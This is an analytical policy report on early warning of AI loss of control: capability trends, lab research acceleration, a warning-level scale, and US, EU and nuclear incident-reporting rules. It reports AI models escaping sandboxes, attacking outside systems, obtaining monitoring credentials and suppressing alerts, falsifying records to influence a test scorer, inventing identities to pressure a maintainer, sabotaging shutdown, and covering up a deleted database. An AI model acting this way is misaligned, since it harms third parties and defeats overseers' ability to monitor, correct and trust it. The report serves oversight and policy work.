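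A month or so later, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought that forecast was much too conservative.

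The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

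An error of that size matters once officials attach a trigger to the measure. A trigger is an indicator level, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to take a named step. Suppose that a government sets one at 100 hours, a number chosen only for illustration. Starting from 27 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months,

months until the trigger = 3.6 × log₂(100 / 27) ≈ 6.8

The wait is about 2.5 months if the true horizon is 2.3 times higher than the estimate, and about 11 months if it is 2.3 times lower. A government that needs six months to prepare would therefore have to set its trigger well below the level that worries it.

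Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

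The larger problem for early warning is that METR's running chart covers public models, while the models a government most needs to know about may never be released to the public. METR may also measure a new public model late or skip it. At the current pace, a six-month-old figure understates the best time horizon by a factor of about three.

Kinniment and colleagues also report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Software tasks suit testing because a computer can check the answer, whereas much of research consists of deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Weakness at such work may be holding back a runaway in AI research. If so,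 sudden improvement at it would be a more important sign than another doubling on software tasks, but METR has far less data on this kind of work.

### How much of the research does AI do?

The runaway in the 2024 loss-of-control scenario starts inside a company whose AI has already made research two to three times faster. An official trying to detect this situation needs to know how fast the company is progressing and how much of any speedup is due to AI. Developers publish several kinds of figures on this, but the figures don't all support the same conclusion.

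The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include how much researchers use agents and what the agents cost relative to staff. Process covers research activity and researchers' own views. Outputs include lines of code, experiments and an index of model capability. Only the capability index comes close to measuring progress. A laboratory could double its code and experiments and still be held back by the same shortage of computing power.

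OpenAI's agents also perform unevenly. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models. Some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day, but that figure measures what OpenAI is willing to spend, and an official would have to ask what the company got for it.

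In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's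 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to each new model while the rate of improvement stays the same, perhaps because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The lab's position might also have changed in the weeks between the statements. But an official who heard only the October statement would have been reassured, while one who heard only the November interview would have been alarmed. A question that specifies a measure and an earlier period for comparison is more useful than "Does AI help with your research?", which is too vague.

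METR got much closer to an answer at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks, up to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of a capability index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

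When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and stressed how uncertain that guess was.

Much of this uncertainty gets lost when people summarize the finding. AP (2026) reported it in one sentence, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This summary is fair, but it omits both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks, and a senior official may see nothing longer.

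The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Adding the latest of the internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from public models alone that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate, but that argument fails when internal models are included.

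Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the company might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

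So the company and an outside evaluator studied much the same data and could not be sure which side of the line the models were on. An official who has only the public version cannot know that the answer was so close. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An unredacted copy would help a government, though perhaps less than it hopes, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

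A survey of the developer's staff is easy to run but a poor substitute. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company's survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

Some critics think the benchmarks exaggerate the whole trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from a capability index with the lengths of real tasks that agents complete inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than a test. Naam also used estimates converted from another index rather than METR's direct measurements. Still,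 a gap that large is a good reason not to set a trigger using one company's figure and then apply it to another's.

### What agents can reach, and who is watching

A model that could escape control is more dangerous when thousands of copies run with access to the developer's code. Officials would want to know how many agents a developer runs internally, which credentials they hold, whether they can reach the internet and whether they can approve their own changes. This information is available from the first day of internal deployment, and an engineer could write most of it down in an afternoon.

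The list may be wrong, however. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached the open internet and entered the systems of real organisations. The instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The earliest case was in April, and Anthropic found it at the end of July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes one run in which Claude published a software package that then ran on fifteen outsiders' machines. Claude had noted in its written reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an actual attack, but then concluded that the environment was staged.

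An official reading the log of that run could draw opposite conclusions. Claude had recognised a boundary and crossed it, which sounds like the start of a loss of control, but it had also been falsely told that nothing around it was real. The official would need the exact instructions and the actual network settings, as well as the log, to choose between these readings.

The institute found three conditions that Anthropic's cases shared with the OpenAI break-in and with incidents during a British government test. The testers had disabled some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet. All three can be known before a test begins, so they are better early indicators than the misbehaviour itself. Many harmless tests will meet at least one of these conditions, so the combination is more informative than any one alone.

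Monitoring failures are easy to overlook because a month without alerts may mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed what they did. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. As this happens, a developer's clean record becomes weaker evidence of good behavior, and officials have more reason to ask how the monitor performs against deliberately planted attacks.

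### Turning signs into a warning level

An official with a dozen ambiguous signs needs a way to combine them. The most developed proposal is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It adapts indications and warning, a method American intelligence analysts used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments.

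The method distinguishes between indicators and indications. Indicators are behaviours to watch for because they could signal progress towards a loss of control, and indications are documented cases of those behaviours. "Indicator" has a narrower meaning here than in the table above, since it excludes facts such as how many agents a company runs.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew their indicators mainly from four closed-door discussions held between April and October 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy specialists. They added interviews and two crisis exercises, and arrived at seven:

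- **Scheming:** a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to comply. Its written reasoning may have gaps or invented explanations.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable users or its own operators, or works with other AI systems to get round human control.
- **Deception:** it creates false beliefs. Its answers may differ between tests and real use.
- **Self-preservation:** it resists shutdown, correction or replacement, or hides its errors.
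- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it seeks access, money, data or human help beyond what it may have. Unexpected network connections and permission requests are typical signs.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues the wrong goal, one that looked right in training. It then fails or does harm in unfamiliar situations.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** its good behaviour gradually decays. Unlogged changes to the model would be a warning.

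They then matched the indicators to known cases. For self-preservation, they cite experiments by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not end it in every model. These cases show that the behaviours occur, but not that they predict a loss of control, because nobody has a confirmed loss of control to test them against.

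The last step is a scale of severity:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together; or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
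| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fail, corrective measures don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

When the institute applied the scale in August 2026, it placed that summer's incidents at Level 2, although one of them met a condition for Level 4: three indicators in a single case. In that incident, which worried the institute most, an agent in the British test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute found indicators of unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation.

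The institute chose Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and all pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. That may well be sensible, since the British institute found no evidence of harm. But the scale does not make clear how many of a level's conditions an event must meet, so two careful officials could rate the same case differently, one at Level 2 and the other at Level 4. The February paper already had this problem. One of its examples is a coding assistant that deleted a company's database and then created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover up the loss. The paper calls the event isolated and quickly contained, yet finds three indicators in it, along with concealment and obvious harm.

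The scale is confusing partly because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on two models that rate different things. Britain's terrorism threat levels describe the danger to a whole country at a given time, while the US scale for cyber incidents rates a single event. An official deciding how urgently to treat one report needs a scale that rates single events.

They also acknowledge that loss of control may arrive by a route nobody foresaw, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that events may move faster than people can respond. The levels have no assigned actions, so reaching one does not yet trigger a response. In a later interview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, its staff said that people often dismiss these behaviours in live systems as "glitches". The list's most immediate use may be to give engineers and junior officials a reason to record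 them.

Somani and colleagues found in their July 2025 RAND study that specialists disagreed about the warning signs of loss of control, which capabilities could lead to it, and how safeguards might affect those capabilities. The institute's paper, seven months later, fills only part of that gap. It lists behaviours that appear only once a model is already capable of them, and it leaves open which test result should worry a government before then. The list also comes from a single working group, so it is still some way short of a consensus.

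Somani and colleagues also noted a weakness in the evidence. Detection relied on developers' own testing and monitoring, with few outside checks, and openly available models could be shared and altered with little oversight. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it.

Officials don't have to wait for that agreement. In the Oman Observer article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of CISA proposed a council that would review the available signals together, identify the most dangerous plausible explanation for them, and record the evidence for and against it. This approach suits AI because each sign has an innocent explanation, but several such explanations may be hard to believe at once.

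### Baseline data, and facts for the first hours

Most indicators are useful only when compared with a normal level. METR could estimate a speed-up at Anthropic because it had figures going back to March 2024. Anthropic's review found six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which could serve as another baseline. If a similar review next year found one in 2,000, officials would have reason to worry, but they would first have to check that the company had run the same kinds of tests and searched for breaches as thoroughly.

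Officials need other facts only once a warning arrives, and then within hours. Facts collected beforehand make these easier to find, since a government that already knows which data centres a developer uses can spend the first hour finding out which of them is running the model.

| Subject | To know before a crisis | To learn within hours |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The developer's data centres and cloud suppliers | Which machines are running the model, and whether copies exist elsewhere |
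| Ability | Test results and trends, including for internal models | Whether the model has done something its tests did not predict |
| Access | The usual number of agents and their permissions | Which credentials the agents hold now, and which systems they have entered |
| Behaviour | The normal rate of alerts, escapes and false alarms | What changed, when it changed, and what staff have already tried |
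| People | A contact at each developer who answers at any hour, and a deputy | Who can order a shutdown, and who can carry it out |
| Communications | A channel outside the developer's own network | Whether the agents can read the messages of the people responding |

The last row is easy to forget. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool, so responders can't assume an internal chat is private.

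Baseline data also goes out of date. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a capability assessment from last winter describes much weaker models. A list of internal deployments may be wrong within weeks, and the engineer listed as a contact may have moved to a competitor.

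## What must developers report by law, and how quickly?

California and the European Union require frontier developers to report some AI incidents, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. No US federal law requires such reports. These rules deal mainly with harm that has already happened, so a developer can obey all of them and still give officials little warning.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the earlier one, so older descriptions of the law may be wrong.

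The EU's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. A code of practice, not the Act itself, sets the number of days developers have to report. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary guideline to help developers comply.

In the table below, the New York deadlines come from PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and the required contents of a report come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York penalties come from Braidwood (2026), by the chief executive of a firm called GLACIS, and are less certain than the rest.

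| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; harm on a catastrophic scale; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
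| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); 24-hour reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour reports go to a suitable authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
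| Internal deployment | Covered; large developers also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments | Covered; a report must state whether internal use was involved | Doubtful for models not yet on the market, because the Act exempts research and testing at that stage |
| Near misses | Only the deception category | Only the deception category | Not on their own |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

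SB 53 counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The maximum penalty for hiding an incident is therefore less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could be fined. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for them.

### What the thresholds leave out

Under SB 53, harm is catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If the 2024 scenarios of Wasil and colleagues came true in California, officials would learn very little in time to act. If a foreign state copied a developer's model weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury. The developer in the biological-weapons scenario would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment, but it could wait until the day it released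 the model, when the government would have no options left.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model seems likely to hurt people soon but has not yet hurt or deceived anyone, the developer has no reporting deadline.

SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the law's best source of early warning, because officials could learn from the summaries about a runaway in AI research before it happens. But three months is a long interval. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR measured, they grow by about 78% between summaries (2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.78).

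Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a confidential portal for both kinds of submission. Incident reports can be very short. In California, they must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. A report can be complete under either law without stating whether the danger is over.

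### What the federal government requires

The United States came closest to a federal reporting duty under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report every quarter. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note, before the department had finished the rule. The testing framework of August 2026 is voluntary, and Mission Local reported in September that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

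General cybersecurity rules fill a small part of the gap. A 2022 act directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. Both rules are about attacks on a company's own systems, so neither requires a developer to report an attack by its model on somebody else.

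### Would the July incident have triggered a report?

At a California state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reach the same conclusion more tentatively. They find that California and New York define a critical safety incident identically, as does Illinois in a similar law, SB 315. Nobody was killed or injured in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply, and it requires an incident to meet several conditions at once. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR's investigators published their findings, so the table adds those findings to their analysis.

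| Condition | Evidence that July met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the records that investigators evaluated | The falsifications were small, and the agents were trying to influence a test scorer |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Agents got round the sandbox and used an internal server without permission | They may have done this without deceiving anyone |
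| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception | The agents were still taking a test |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents attacked an uninvolved company without instructions | The lasting harm was modest |

Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet. They also object that a developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception, or pointed to a greater risk, until somebody has investigated it, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

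California's law excludes evaluations only in its deception category, and only when they are designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further than the statute when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Under that reading, developers could treat almost anything that went wrong in a test as exempt.

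Snow gave the state's view 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so less evidence about deception was public then. The falsified records somewhat strengthen the case for a report, but probably not enough.

A later discovery may fit the deception category better. According to Boone's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were in ordinary internal use, so OpenAI would have a harder time invoking the exclusion for evaluations. It could still argue that the agents had not deceived anyone or that the risk had not materially increased.

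The EU's rules offer the strongest argument that a report was mandatory in July. OpenAI has signed the code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. But the Act itself defines a serious incident by a list of harms, and it is debatable whether access to five customer datasets is one of them. The exemption for research and testing may cover the research model that did most of the damage, because that model was never on the market. The exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

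Suppose that each set of rules had been in force and had covered the incident. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the deadlines would have been:

| Rules | Did the incident qualify? | Last day to report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | 4 August | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act | Probably not; the law was also not yet in force | 23 July | Department of Financial Services |
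| EU code of practice | Arguably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July | AI Office |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before all three dates, so a shorter deadline running from the same day would have gained nothing. If the deadline had instead run from 27 June, when OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to the agents, a report due within 72 hours would have arrived by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. But by 27 June nothing had happened that clearly counts as an incident under any of these laws.

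There is no public record of a filing about the incident under any of these laws. OpenAI may have filed a report that isn't public, since SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public-records law. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The reported statement doesn't name the authorities or give dates.

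### Attempts to widen the law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training or evaluation.

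OpenAI's proposed definition covered only conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify, but the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July probably wouldn't. Nor would an agent that escaped to the internet and did nothing there.

The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and the incident definition seems not to have changed. The main AI safety measures that WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights are AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system for independent AI audits. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents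 among the tasks ahead. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers, but that review does not cover the definition of an incident.

### How nuclear plants report within an hour

US nuclear plants have long had much shorter deadlines. 10 CFR 50.72 sorts events by urgency and requires the operator to report them by telephone to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A companion rule, 10 CFR 50.73, gives the operator 60 days to submit a written report on the more significant events.

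| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency; staff depart from the licence conditions to protect the public |
| 4 hours | Operators begin a shutdown that the licence requires; a safety system shuts down a running reactor unexpectedly |
| 8 hours | A major safety barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have stopped a safety system from doing its job |
| 60 days | A written report on what happened and why |

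An hour is enough because the operator has very little left to decide. Each plant agrees beforehand on a set of triggers called emergency action levels, which are instrument readings or observable conditions that put an event in one of four emergency classes. Staff have 15 minutes to classify an event once the signs are available, and the hour starts when they declare the emergency. They don't need to know the cause, and they can withdraw a report that turns out to be mistaken.

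The operator calls the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed day and night, on a telephone system dedicated to these notices. If the NRC asks, the plant must keep the line open while the event continues.

AI developers could copy parts of this arrangement. For example, they could have to report any agent that reaches the internet from a test environment meant to be isolated. An engineer can recognise that event without deciding whether the agent was deceptive. Under such a rule, OpenAI's staff would have made a call in late May. Other AI dangers have no equally clear sign. Reactor engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail, but AI specialists still disagree about which test results should count as a warning of loss of control.

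### An incident regime for AI

The most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to AI is Ortega's (2025) *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Ortega, of Apollo Research, argues that frontier AI belongs with nuclear power, aviation and some biological research as a "security-critical" sector, where the worst accidents or attacks could kill thousands of people in a short time. Ortega concedes that the AI systems of early 2025 probably posed no such threat, but bases the case on how quickly their dangerous capabilities were growing.

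The regime would work as follows:

1. **The developer writes a national security case.** Before releasing a frontier system, it sets out a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. A broad claim, such as "this system does not create an unacceptable cyber threat", rests on narrower ones. One might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Each narrow claim needs evidence.
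2. **The case defines an incident.** An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. Nobody has to be hurt, so near misses count.
3. **The developer notifies a government agency.** It must do so immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.
4. **The agency contains the harm.** Where appropriate, it coordinates an emergency response.
5. **The agency investigates.** It gets extensive access to test the system from outside, some access to its internal workings, and the relevant documents.
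6. **The agency makes the whole industry fix the problem.** It can require every relevant developer to improve its security and safety procedures, including those that had no incident.

The definition in step 2 avoids the main weakness of SB 53, because a developer can report that an assumption has failed before anyone knows how much harm will follow. If a security case had claimed that OpenAI's sandbox could contain its agents, the discovery on 27 June would have weakened that claim, and the agency would have heard by 28 June, 13 days before the break-in.

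But Ortega designed the regime for systems that a company has already released, and mentions only in a footnote that developers could also write these cases for internal deployment. Without that extension, the agency probably would have heard nothing about the research model and would have heard about GPT-5.6 Sol only if its case had made a relevant claim.

The developer also writes the case, so it has some control over what it must later report. A company that makes a few vague claims will have few incidents to report. The agency would need the power to reject a weak case before release, which would bring the regime close to licensing. Ortega does not claim the regime is enough by itself, and suggests that customers and companies building on a model may also need a way to report incidents.

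### Objections to a wider duty

A broad definition could bring an agency more reports than it can handle. Almost every new method for tricking a model weakens some claim about its safeguards, and researchers publish such methods all the time. Containment failures seem likely to produce a more manageable number of reports. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Even if all of them had happened in one month, an office would have received about four reports per working day. The definition could start with events like these, and developers could report weaker signs in a periodic summary.

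Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest requiring rapid reports only for a small set of severe incidents and allowing more time for others, so that engineers can concentrate on stopping the harm. They put events like the Hugging Face breach in the slower group, which seems wrong if the reports are meant to serve as warnings, because OpenAI's agents were still attacking the company's own systems eight days after that breach began. They also suggest sending a minimal notice immediately and the details once the incident is over, which would suit this case better.

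The nuclear industry has made a similar complaint. In 2018 its trade group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to drop the rapid notices for events short of an emergency, partly because the inspectors stationed at each plant already hear about them. An AI agency with staff stationed at developers might eventually need fewer formal reports, but no US agency has such staff yet.

Developers also worry about their secrets, and an incident report can be dangerous in the wrong hands. A description of how agents disabled OpenAI's monitoring, for example, would help anyone who wanted to do it again. SB 53 handles both concerns fairly well. It exempts reports from public-records requests, requires Cal OES to restrict access to internal-use reports to staff who need them, and requires officials to weigh trade secrets and security before sharing an incident report. Developers may redact the documents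 they publish but must keep the full versions for five years. These protections weaken the argument that secrecy justifies a narrow definition, but they depend on the security of a state agency that would hold valuable material about several competing companies.

A more serious problem is that companies have an incentive not to look for incidents. The reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, and a company with poor monitoring will discover fewer. California's rules on internal-use summaries create the same incentive. A developer must summarise any assessment it makes, but the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. The developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages the risks of internal use, but it decides what the framework says.

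New York's law helps a little by counting the reporting deadline from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which discourages companies from delaying final confirmation. In California, by contrast, the duty begins only once an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York's rule still does nothing about a company that never suspected an incident. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, and would let companies submit some findings in anonymous, combined form so that they aren't punished for looking for risks. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training would address the problem more directly.

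California also has few ways to check whether developers comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, Xinhua reports. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

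Even a prompt and honest report to a state might never reach a national security official. Under SB 53, Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but the law sets no deadline for the review. Cal OES or the attorney general may then send a report to the federal government, but neither has to. The law does not expressly allow them to pass on the internal-use summaries. A summary that warned of a runaway in AI research could therefore stay with the state and never reach the officials able to act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions of this kind because states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with a national security threat themselves.

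Making the transfer compulsory for urgent reports would be a small change to the text, but someone in the federal government would have to be ready to receive them. SB 53 also allows for a federal reporting rule, though none exists yet. If the federal government adopts one that is equivalent or stricter, Cal OES may let developers comply with it instead, even if it requires no report to California. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a similar provision in New York. Federal officials would then receive reports first, and the states might not receive them at all.

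## What can a government learn beyond the reports the law requires?

To learn of a danger before it becomes a reportable incident, a government can test models itself, question the people who build them, place observers inside the companies and look for evidence outside them. In the United States, almost everything officials learn from inside a developer depends on the developer's consent, so it matters who could cut off each source as well as what it reveals.

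| Source | What it can show first | What it misses | Who can shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government model testing | A dangerous ability, some weeks before release | Models the company never plans to release; how the company uses its agents | The developer, or the administration |
| Staff interviews | A change in the pace of research; worries nobody has written down | Whatever staff don't know or won't say | The developer, as long as interviews are voluntary |
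| Embedded assessors | Misbehaviour in training and internal use | Anything outside the agreed scope | The developer |
| Hotlines and whistleblowers | A danger that managers have played down | Dangers that no employee recognises | Nobody directly, but a company can frighten its staff |
| Computing data | A large new data centre or training run | What the machines are computing | Chip sellers and cloud companies, unless a law obliges them to report |
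| Cyber-defence data | An attack in progress | Incidents that stay inside the developer | Victims who keep quiet |
| Foreign intelligence | A plan to steal model weights | Most of what American companies do | The target, by changing how it communicates |
| Public sources | Stray traces of agents; complaints from users | Private logs and unreleased models | Whoever takes the page down |

### Testing the models

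In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier partnerships it had renegotiated. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent institute, NIST, the center tests models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because officials need to know whether a model could help with an attack, and a test of the ordinary version may show only that it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can take part, so a worrying result may reach several agencies at once.

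In June, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the government another way to learn about AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

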